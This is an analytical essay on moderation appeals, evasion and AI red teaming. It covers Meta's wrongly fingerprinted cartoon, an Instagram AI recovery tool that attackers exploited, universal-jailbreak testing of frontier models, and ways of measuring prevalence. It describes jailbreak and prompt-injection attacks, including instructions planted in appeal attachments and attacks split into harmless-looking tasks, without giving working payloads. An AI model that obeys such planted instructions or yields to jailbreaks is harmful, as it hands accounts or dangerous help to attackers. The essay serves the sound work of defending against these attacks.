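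Overturn rates vary widely between platforms. In Maynard's figures, the shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the complaints it decided, TikTok 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. Differences in how often moderators make mistakes probably don't explain the whole gap. A seller whose product is removed loses money and may have documents proving that the product is legal, so sellers may appeal mainly when they can win. YouTube also suspended users about 1.5 million times for "manifestly unfounded" complaints, as the DSA allows. It may receive a great many hopeless appeals, but the threat of suspension could also discourage people with good ones.

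Out-of-court figures need similar care. Maynard found that 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes decided in that half-year went against the platform, but a body can reach such a figure without reading many posts. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that 7,378 of the centre's 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 were default decisions, which it makes in the user's favour when the platform fails to send the content. When the centre did see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Even these cases are unusual, since platforms decided about 3,000 internal complaints for every dispute that reached an outside body.

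Most of the defaults concern suspended accounts. Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. A user who wins by default gets a decision that Meta can ignore, and the centre receives messages every week from people who expected more. The centre overturned only 35% of the suspensions it could examine, so many of the people who won by default might have lost a proper review.

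Compliance also depends on the platform. At User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, TikTok followed the outcome in nearly 90% of cases and Meta in about 13%, according to Eder and colleagues. Two of them work for User Rights, which benefits when platforms take it seriously, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

### Appeals from people who report posts

Someone whose coded insult gets past the filter has no reason to appeal, so a platform learns nothing about successful evasion from posters' appeals, however well it handles them. The people who reported the post are the most likely to notice that the filter missed it, so they need a right to appeal as well. The DSA gives them one, including access to the out-of-court bodies.

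These appeals reveal many mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed over 2,100 posts that platforms had left up and disagreed with the platform in 63% of cases, compared with 52% for posts that platforms had removed. The figure for reported hate speech left online was 70%. Many of these disputes came from organisations that know a particular language or kind of abuse. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its disputes, mostly over hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or platforms had never assessed. Such groups choose their cases, so the 84% doesn't show how often platforms misjudge Slovak posts, but the posts are good examples for training a model.

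After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the nonprofit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram. Many of the comments compared Black players to monkeys, which Meta's guidelines already covered. By the time of its report, the centre had reviewed 20 of the disputes and disagreed with Meta about all of them, yet several of the posts stayed up.

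Platforms can also close a reporter's appeal without reading it. Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an Instagram user who reported an explicit AI-generated image of an Indian public figure. Meta's system closed the report because no one reviewed it within 48 hours, then automatically closed the user's appeal. Meta removed the image and disabled the account that posted it only after the Oversight Board chose the case.

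Some people who report content never learn that they can appeal. KPMG, an accountancy firm, compared the 2024/2025 audits of platforms under the DSA and found that 43% were negative about whether platforms sent timely decisions that explained how to challenge them. No other duty had as many negative results.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes a journalist who found two Instagram posts showing a bullseye over her face and got Meta to act by complaining to employees she knew. After their first request, Meta removed a different post that was abusive but not threatening. It dealt with the threats and banned the account only after a second request. The Board pointed out that someone without contacts at Meta would have had no way to get help.

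Reporters' appeals don't help with hateful posts in closed groups, which hardly anybody reports in the first place.

### One wrong fingerprint and 215 appeals

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest that showed three officers beating somebody on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a hash bank for criminal organisations, and software then removed every identical copy it found. Meta says two reviewers must agree before an image enters that kind of bank. Only three people had viewed the user's post, and nobody had reported it.

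The user appealed and lost. Meta dropped its original reason and decided that the cartoon incited violence, which was also wrong. But users won 210 of the 215 appeals against removals of the cartoon, or 98%. Each successful appeal restored one copy, but the cartoon stayed in the bank, so the software could keep removing other copies.

The appeals did trigger an alert to Meta's engineers, but nobody had acted on it when the Board raised the case with Meta about a month later. Meta then restored the remaining copies and cancelled the penalties for the removals. It did not allow the Board to publish the total number of removals, which would have shown how many people lost the cartoon without appealing.

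When an appeal succeeds, the company should therefore look for the cause of the mistake as well as restore the post. Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some of its teams were adopting. It pauses matching for an image after a few successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of the total, so somebody can check whether the image belongs in the bank. For some established banks, Meta said it could identify images with many appeals within 48 hours.

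A few appeals are enough to flag an image that may not belong in a bank. Suppose reviewers wrongly grant 5% of appeals about images that do belong. The chance that at least three of the first five appeals about such an image succeed is about 0.1%. For an image with the cartoon's success rate, it is over 99.9%. A circuit breaker that stopped removals when at least three of the first five appeals succeeded would almost certainly have stopped the cartoon's removals after five appeals instead of letting them continue past 215.

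The Board says Meta has since formed a team to manage the banks and introduced a system that detects spikes of wrongly matched content. Meta refused to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that figures for one part of its system could mislead people because a later step may correct an earlier mistake. In this case the later step corrected 210 mistakes, but only after 215 people appealed.

The same approach would also work for classifiers and LLM moderators. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals on Meta's platforms. A sudden rise in successful appeals is a good early sign of such a bug. Staff could group successful appeals by rule, language and model version to find the cause. They could then run the corrected system on earlier removals and reverse the wrong ones, including those nobody appealed.

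However, a circuit breaker also makes appeals more valuable to attackers. If three successful appeals can pause a fingerprint, someone trying to spread a banned video needs to fool reviewers only three times to get every copy through. The pause should immediately send the file to a senior reviewer, and for material such as child abuse images, the company should keep blocking copies until that reviewer decides.

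### The support tool that gave accounts away

In spring 2026, attackers hijacked 20,225 Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support tool for people locked out of their accounts. According to Meta's breach notice to Maine's attorney general, quoted in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026), the tool failed to check whether the email address it was given matched the one on the account. It therefore sent attackers password-reset links for other people's accounts. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, were not exposed.

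According to *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026), the thefts began around 17 April and Meta discovered the problem on 31 May, more than six weeks later. Attackers stole roughly 460 accounts a day, gaining access to private messages, birth dates and contact details. Meta disabled the tool and the faulty code, cancelled all outstanding reset links and made affected users prove their identity again. It promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems.

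Meta says the AI tool worked as intended and blames a bug in a separate piece of code, while Whittaker writes that hackers tricked the chatbot simply by asking. Either way, the defence is to keep proof of ownership outside the model. Ordinary software can compare two email addresses and refuse a mismatch every time, however convincing the conversation. A support worker may also be deceived, but would have struggled to approve 460 false claims a day.

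These were requests to recover an account, not appeals against a moderation decision, so the thefts don't show that attackers often win such appeals. But a system that decides appeals over bans has the same power to return an account, and the same protections would help:

- The company can send a warning to the old email address or phone and wait a day or two before changing anything, which gives the real owner time to object.
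- It can limit how many resets to new addresses the tool approves. At 50 a day, attackers could have taken at most about 2,200 accounts between 17 April and 31 May.
- It can require stronger proof for accounts that would be especially useful to a thief, such as those with many followers or a linked payment card.

These measures also make things harder for honest people. Someone who has lost both phone and email can't respond to a warning, and an attacker could use up the daily limit by flooding the tool. A company therefore needs staff who can check documents in unusual cases.

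People whose accounts are stolen can also lose them over the thief's posts, and may find no outside body willing to hear their appeal. Some people who wrote to the Oversight Board said Meta had disabled their accounts after strangers took them over. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts, and Eder and colleagues report that Hungary's out-of-court body rejected cases about suspensions that followed a hack.

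Meta's new text box and attachments will give attackers another way in if an LLM reads them. The person appealing writes the text, and LLMs sometimes treat instructions in a document as if they came from the company. To limit the damage, Meta could let the model summarise the evidence and recommend a decision, but not restore accounts. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Martha Dimitratou, founder of the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. She also wants Meta to explain who will check the attachments and what part automation will play. She is thinking of users' rights, but a security engineer would also want to know how the attachments are handled.

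### How much to explain

An explanation can help a scammer, but a shopkeeper can't write a useful appeal without one.

Many users do respond to explanations. In early 2025 Meta began letting people who had broken a less serious rule for the first time avoid a penalty by completing a short lesson about the rule. The Oversight Board reports that nearly 3 million people started the lesson within three months, and over 80% of them finished it. They may have finished it mainly to avoid the penalty, and the Board gives no figures on whether they broke fewer rules afterwards.

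Refusing to explain a block has a limited effect on evasion, because attackers can learn from the block itself, as the attacking program in the study by Xin and colleagues showed. But a detailed explanation can save an attacker several attempts. Suppose any one of 16 features of an advertisement could have caused the block. A scammer who changes half of the remaining possible causes each time can find the right one in four tries. If the platform names the feature, the scammer can skip those tries. This matters most when the scammer loses a verified account with each failed attempt.

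A notice that names the rule but not the clue that led to detection avoids most of this problem. A scammer already knows that the advertisement is a scam, so learning that it broke the fraud rule doesn't help. The shopkeeper may not have known that fraud was the concern, and can now send receipts or a business licence. The notice can also identify the post and disclose that software made the decision, as the DSA requires, without revealing that the account shares a bank card with a known fraudster.

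This still leaves some honest people unable to defend themselves. If the shopkeeper shares the card with a brother who runs scams, they would need to see the hidden clue to know what to explain. An outside body could examine such evidence in confidence, but platforms would have to cooperate far more than they do now.

The DSA makes an exception for large volumes of deceptive commercial content, which a platform can remove without a statement of reasons. This keeps spammers from collecting explanations in bulk. It also means an honest business may not receive an explanation if a classifier mistakes it for a spammer.

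Keeping a detection method secret is easier to defend than keeping the rule itself secret. The Board found that Meta's internal criteria for hate groups' symbols were much broader than its public description, so users could break a rule they couldn't read. Meta has agreed to publish an update, which it can do without listing every symbol its software recognises. Some of its public rules are also inconsistent. The Board noticed that one page about penalties set the threshold for a 30-day restriction at five strikes, while another set it at ten. Correcting such a contradiction helps honest users and gives attackers almost no useful information.

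No published study seems to measure how much evaders learn from removal notices. A platform could test this by sending some suspected scammers a notice that names the rule and others a vaguer one, then comparing how soon each group gets new advertisements past moderation. The test would have to exclude anyone with a plausible claim to innocence.

### Blocked or banned by an AI developer

When a chatbot refuses a question, the user usually has no formal way to appeal. They can reword the question and try again, but an evader would do the same, and a safeguard that tracks blocked requests may count the new attempt against them. An AI developer could add a button for reporting a mistaken refusal. Pressing it would send the exchange for review without unlocking the answer, and many reports about one topic would suggest that a filter needed repair. Attackers would use the button too, so the developer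 should check the reports before using them to retrain anything.

OpenAI lets banned users appeal, but European law probably gives them less help than it gives users of a social platform. The DSA's rules on complaints and out-of-court bodies cover services that distribute users' material to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't easily fit. EU data protection law may be more useful, because it lets people contest a fully automated decision that significantly affects them and ask for a person to intervene. That might cover a programmer who loses a tool needed for work, but not a casual user.

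The closest thing to a guide is the Oversight Board's June 2026 ruling on the account that threatened the journalist, its first ruling on a permanent ban. The Board agreed that Meta was right to ban the account, which had more than 70,000 followers, but criticised how Meta handles bans in general. The Board had received over 750 public comments, largely from people who said they did not understand their bans or thought them wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material, and some said it had rejected their appeals within moments. People with a grievance were the most likely to write in, so the comments can't show how common wrongful bans are.

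The Board set out principles for the whole social media industry. A banned user should learn which rule they broke and what part automation played, keep access to their record of past violations, and be able to argue their case in writing. The Board considers an appeal ineffective if the company runs the same facts through the same automated process again. It wants companies to prioritize human review of borderline cases, especially where a single violation leads to a permanent ban. It would also like more penalties between a warning and a permanent ban, such as a long suspension. Because the case was a pilot, none of this is a formal recommendation, even to Meta.

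Most of these principles would work for AI developers. A different model, or a person who hasn't seen the first verdict, could do the second review. A novelist banned over a violent scene could explain the plot and submit earlier chapters. The developer could name the rule on violence without revealing which combination of messages triggered the flag. It would also need to check for linked accounts before restoring a banned one, since the Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second account that OpenAI missed.

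Access to the record is harder to provide. A ban can lock users out of the conversations they need for their appeal, so the developer should let them read the flagged messages, but not chatbot replies that contain dangerous instructions. An outside reviewer would need to see everything. The user could consent to that, but people often tell chatbots about relatives and colleagues who haven't consented.

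## Do red teams and audits find the evasion that matters?

People who get past a filter don't appeal, and often nobody reports them, so a company has to search for successful evasion to learn about it. A red team, meaning people or programs that attack a system with its owner's permission, can show that a disguise works before an offender discovers it. An audit checks how a system has performed in practice, for example by examining a random sample of posts. A red team can't show how often evasion happens, and a random sample is unlikely to include the rarest kinds.

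### Testing before launch

A platform with a new rule against selling fake medicines can start by asking a dozen reviewers to apply the draft to the same 300 posts. If half of them would remove an advertisement for herbal tea, the wording needs work. Engineers can then run the new classifier in shadow mode, where it flags live posts but doesn't remove them. If it flags 30,000 posts a day when the team expected about 2,000, they can find out why before any seller loses an account.

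Shadow mode is a good way to test how a system treats innocent posts, but it reveals little about evasion because sellers have no reason to disguise an advertisement that nobody is removing. The disguises mostly appear after launch. To see the disguises sooner, the platform has to ask people who know the trade in fake medicines to try to get advertisements past the classifier.

AI developers have a similar test with a similar weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company had a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new final answer for past conversations with GPT-5.5. Software labelled the new answers, and OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 would break its harassment policy. When it used the same method to simulate GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real record, the median error was a factor of 1.2. But the forecast leaves out any tricks people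 would invent for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the users in those conversations were talking to GPT-5.5.

OpenAI used red teams to look for new attacks. Four private organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month. They could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels, which a real attacker can't. OpenAI also ran programs that searched for attacks automatically, using computing time equivalent to running one A100, a common AI chip, for more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years).

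Other exercises are open to the public. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) describes a workforce that includes staff experts, contractors, gig workers and unpaid volunteers. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports that one exercise with the security company Gray Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. Many of those may come from the same few weaknesses, so a large total doesn't necessarily mean the developers learned a lot.

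### One attack from discovery to retest

OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many different forbidden requests without a redesign. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of computer security tasks. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time. After OpenAI added protections, the same attack succeeded 0% of the time.

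Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also tested the model against jailbreaks from previous testing periods. Such tests can show whether an update has undone an earlier fix.

The 0% applies to only one attack. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block those too, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. A retest should therefore include new variations of the attack, preferably written by someone who hasn't seen the fix.

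It should also include harmless work. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they can get in the way of legitimate users. A company could reach 0% by refusing every question about computer security, but then a hospital's security staff couldn't use the model either.

### How much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard

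*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bug bounty on an early version of Anthropic's filters. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions with a single "universal" jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded, but the early version refused too many harmless questions. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a less restrictive version to the public, with eight levels to pass. Of the 339 people who took part, four passed all eight within about a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The second result is more informative because a usable filter has to let ordinary questions through.

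The fullest series of results comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tried. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, compares different kinds of misuse on one model in *State of Jailbreaks*. The team also features in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The research organisation FAR.AI measured cost instead of time in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

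| What the testers attacked | Effort needed to defeat the safeguards |
|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes for the first, over 7 hours for the second |
| One model, two kinds of misuse | 5 hours for biological misuse, 10 minutes for other harmful content |
| OpenAI's newest chatbot in spring 2026, hacking advice | About 6 hours |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026, chemical, biological or cyber attacks | Under $300 each |
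| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same test | No universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000 |

The seven hours are real progress, but the figure comes from one of the best-defended subjects. More capable models also don't automatically have better safeguards. In data from a public contest, the UK AI Security Institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance to attack. The developer's investment in defence seems to matter much more.

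The institute kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours, while FAR.AI found none. The institute's testers had seen the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the monitor's reasoning, and OpenAI had worked to block their attacks by launch. These differences could explain the gap, and they show why a red team's failure to break a system is weak evidence unless readers know what the team had to work with.

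The time testers take to find a jailbreak can differ from the time a real attacker would need. In earlier tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI turned off some of its protections and enforcement so that the institute could examine parts of the system separately. A real attacker might lose the account after the first hour. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can share it, so others don't have to spend seven hours finding it themselves.

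The Facebook engineers' attack-and-defence cycle shows how much response time matters. If an attacker needs seven hours to find a new jailbreak and the company needs three days to discover and block each one, a working jailbreak exists 91% of the time. If the company needs only three hours, the figure falls to 30%.

### How instructions change what red teams find

A red team's results also depend on what its organisers ask for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some simply told testers to make the AI behave badly, while others defined each type of harm.

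The researchers then tested how much this matters. They took instructions from five real exercises and had an AI model rewrite each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which might range from just "physical harm" to one particular weapon. An attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 resulting sets of instructions and tried them on five models, including a copy of itself, making 22,500 attempts. Another model judged whether each of the 20,812 usable answers gave harmful help.

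| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Broad, intermediate or narrow description of the harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of the harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). For an attack that works 17% of the time, a factor of 1.24 raises the rate to about 20%. This modest change could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models if their developers used different instructions.

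The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for the type and detail of harm. The researchers compared exercises that already had examples with exercises that didn't, rather than adding or removing examples themselves. With only five original exercises, some other difference between them could explain the results. All the testers were AI models, so human testers might react differently. A repeat with a stronger attacking model gave the same main patterns.

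A higher success rate isn't always better, because the judge counted mild and severe harms together. On one well-guarded model, broad requests about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and the narrowest ones 5.3%, perhaps because naming a weapon triggered a refusal. An organiser who wanted a high success rate would keep the instructions broad, even if narrow attacks tested the more dangerous case.

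Giving a red team examples of coded language could narrow what it tries. A team that receives ten known code words will probably produce many variations on them and may never try an innocent-looking picture. A platform could give one group the examples and another only a description of the harm, then compare what they find. Feffer and colleagues want red-team organisers to publish their instructions, or at least describe them where the exact text would help attackers.

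### The charge of security theater

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues published a survey of AI red teaming with the phrase "silver bullet or security theater" in its title. Security theater makes people feel safer without protecting them much. They argued that red teaming generally lacked structure and standards, and offered a list of questions for organisers to answer and document. Without those answers, a company could pick the testers, the targets and the deadline, then announce that it had "red-teamed" its model, and outsiders would not know what that meant.

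The GPT-5.6 tests are a fairly good reply. Testers found a working attack, which led to a fix, and the company disclosed that a government team had beaten its safeguards in every round. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours suggests that developers can learn from such testing, although the institute credits several new layers of defence as well.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though the institute expected to find more jailbreaks, which raises the question of what result would have stopped the launch. OpenAI says some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, so it tries to make them hard to find and to stop attackers at later steps. That is reasonable, but a company that takes this approach should say in advance how much effort finding one should take. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard built from defences that developers already use, which would at least give outsiders something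 to compare a company with.

Outside testers can't impose such a standard by themselves. According to The Star, the UK institute has no regulatory power, receives no information about how companies train their top models, and keeps much of its own research private. It depends on companies to give it access and fix the problems it finds.

Automation could make red teaming more thorough, or it could just increase the number of attacks a company can publicize. Zhang and colleagues compare automated red teaming with content moderation, where companies used software to process more posts while moderators faced pressure to work faster. They prefer software that helps skilled testers, for instance by writing variations on an expert's attack so that the expert has time to think of a different one.

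### What real offenders do

Abuse investigations reveal rather different opponents. Meta removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025. It also found an Iranian influence network in which fake "creator" accounts posed as figures such as political scientists and fake "amplifier" accounts spread their posts. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed more than 344,000 ads for apps that make fake nude images of real people.

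These operations rely more on numbers and organisation than on a single clever disguise. A red team that submits posts one at a time might find every weakness in a classifier and still not learn whether the platform can stop a network that replaces its accounts faster than it loses them. The hackers who split an attack into harmless-looking tasks for Anthropic's coding tool would also have passed many tests that check one message at a time.

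Some offenders do use the kind of attack that red teams study. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Universal jailbreaks would also be especially dangerous if someone planning a biological attack had one, so it makes sense to test for them without waiting for a real case to investigate.

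A more realistic exercise would give testers a budget, let them buy or build accounts on a closed copy of the platform, and ask them to keep a fake scam running for two weeks. The platform would count how many simulated users saw the scam before it disappeared. Horwitz's test of Meta's advertising system came closer to this than most red teaming does, because it involved renting access to protected accounts as well as writing an advertisement.

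Investigators' findings can also become tests. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's safety monitor on examples that included conversations supplied by its investigations team, borderline cases from real use, and artificial ones. The whole system caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the hacking examples. The examples were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't show what share of real attacks the system catches.

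Investigations also miss tactics, because they describe only the offenders somebody caught. Comparing the investigators' list of evasion tactics with a red team's gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. If investigators know of 40 tactics and a red team independently finds 50, with ten on both lists, then investigators already knew a fifth of what the red team found. If they know the same share of all tactics, there are about 200, and 120 are on neither list. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy tactics first.

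### Measuring how often evasion succeeds

A disguise that fools a classifier nine times out of ten may be a minor problem if hardly anyone uses it. A platform can measure prevalence, which is how much forbidden content people see. It picks views at random, whether or not any filter or user flagged the content, and has trained people label what was on the screen. Counting views instead of posts gives more weight to widely seen posts.

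If labellers find five violations in 10,000 randomly sampled views, the estimated violation rate is 0.05%. Such a small count could easily have been three or eight by chance, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.02% to 0.12%. If the true rate were 0.12%, labellers would find 12 violations on average, and five or fewer only about 2% of the time.

The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of violations in the sample. As a share of the estimate, the typical error is about

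1 / √*k*

where *k* is the number of violations found. With five violations it is about 45%, and with 100 it is 10%. At a prevalence of 0.05%, finding 100 violations takes about 200,000 views, which is a lot of work for one rule in one language. A platform that samples only a few thousand views in Amharic can't tell whether evasion there has doubled.

Random sampling works even less well for rare, severe harms. If a sample of *n* views contains no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 / *n*, at 95% confidence. A platform that finds no violations in 10,000 views could therefore still have a rate of 0.03%, which is 300,000 violating views a day on a service with a billion daily views. If a harm appears in one view in 10 million, the platform would need to label about 30 million views to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

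Counting views can also understate a severe harm. A blackmail message to a teenager may have only one view. Platforms have to look for such cases through red teams, victims' reports, fingerprints of known files and investigations of linked accounts, even though none of these can show how common the harm is.

### When labellers miss the disguise

A random sample includes disguised posts, but they count as violations only if the labellers recognise them. If *p* is the true prevalence, *s* the share of violations that labellers recognise and *f* the share of acceptable views that they wrongly label as violations, then

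measured prevalence = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose 0.10% of content violates the rules, and labellers recognise 60% of violations but also mislabel 0.04% of everything else as violating. They will report a prevalence of 0.10%, which is right only because the missed violations and false positives cancel out. If a new code word then spreads, the true prevalence might double to 0.20% while the share of violations they recognise halves to 30%. They will still report 0.10%, so the platform will conclude that nothing has changed.

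Meta's figures show how much the labelling matters. Its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gives a similar explanation for an increase in violent and graphic content on Facebook. If the new labels are more accurate, Meta had been underestimating this content without knowing it.

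In March 2026 Meta announced that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, Meta said that the prevalence of nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and credited LLMs with closing gaps in enforcement. The improvement may well be real, but if similar models both moderate posts and label the sample used to measure prevalence, a disguise that gets past one will probably get past the other, and measured prevalence will fall as evasion succeeds.

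To guard against this, a platform can have specialists label part of the sample, hiding the AI's answer and mixing in known violations as it would for other reviewers. If the known violations are disguised posts from outside monitoring groups, the results also give an estimate of *s*. This only tests disguises that somebody already knows, so the platform should keep some old samples and label them again when it learns a new code, to see how much it had missed.

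AI developers also face a privacy problem. For its forecasts, OpenAI sampled only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and it excluded conversations with images or audio. Someone planning a crime has a good reason to opt out, so the sample may contain too few of the people it is most important to detect.

### Tests that the law forbids

Red teams can't test every safeguard by trying to produce the forbidden material. US federal law makes it a crime to create or possess child sexual abuse material, with no general exemption for AI safety testing, so a tester who got a model to generate such an image could be breaking the law. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved AI developers and child-protection organisations test models for this risk under strict conditions.

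Developers can still test much of the system around the model. With generation turned off, they can check whether a filter blocks a written request. They can put the fingerprint of a harmless picture in a test bank, upload altered copies, and see whether the matching and reporting steps work. An organisation with legal authority to hold real abuse files could run a developer's classifier on them and return only the scores.

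These tests don't show what the model would produce if a request got past the filter, and the developer may learn this only from a real offender. Testers also need instructions from lawyers before they start, including whom to tell and what to do with the file if a model unexpectedly generates illegal material.

### The strain on testers

Red-teamers often have to imagine and write the abuse that a moderator only has to read. To test whether a model will produce racist propaganda, a tester may spend hours pretending to be a white supremacist. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which testers described guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts, and some felt worse about themselves as they got better at the work. Testers in an Anthropic study, however, felt positive about their tasks.

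Pendse and colleagues compare red-teaming with several other jobs, including content moderation, and suggest which kinds of support from those jobs could also help red-teamers. Moderators found disturbing videos easier to bear with the sound off and the picture small. Red-teamers can do the same when they check generated videos, though muting won't help someone who is testing a voice assistant. Their managers can also limit how long they spend on the worst subjects and rotate them between projects.

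Talking to colleagues may help more than formal counselling. In one study, moderators who talked to colleagues had less distress, while those who used mental health services did not have significantly less. People in greater distress may be more likely to seek counselling, so this doesn't show that counselling fails. Many moderators also avoided counselling because they feared upsetting the counsellor or worried their employer would find out. Pendse and colleagues recommend paid peer supporters who have done the job, and confidential care from providers clearly separate from the company.

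Testers also need help with the role-playing, which most moderators don't do. Actors have routines for leaving a disturbing character behind, such as discussing the part with others afterwards or moving to a different room. A tester who works from home could use a separate computer profile for attacks and close it after each session. Confidentiality agreements may stop testers from describing an attack to friends, but not necessarily from discussing how it felt.

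Pendse and colleagues have not tested these measures on red-teamers, and contractors may not get them. Many testers work from project to project without health benefits from the company whose model they attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest software that makes realistic images look like drawings, and training that starts with milder material. Automated attacks reduce the need for role-playing, but people still have to check the results. In the framing study, researchers read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while reviewing their programs' output.

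Companies can also tell testers what happened to their findings. Moderators felt most motivated when they learned that their work had helped someone, such as a child in danger, but they rarely found out because police investigations were confidential. A developer that fixes a jailbreak can usually tell the person who found it.
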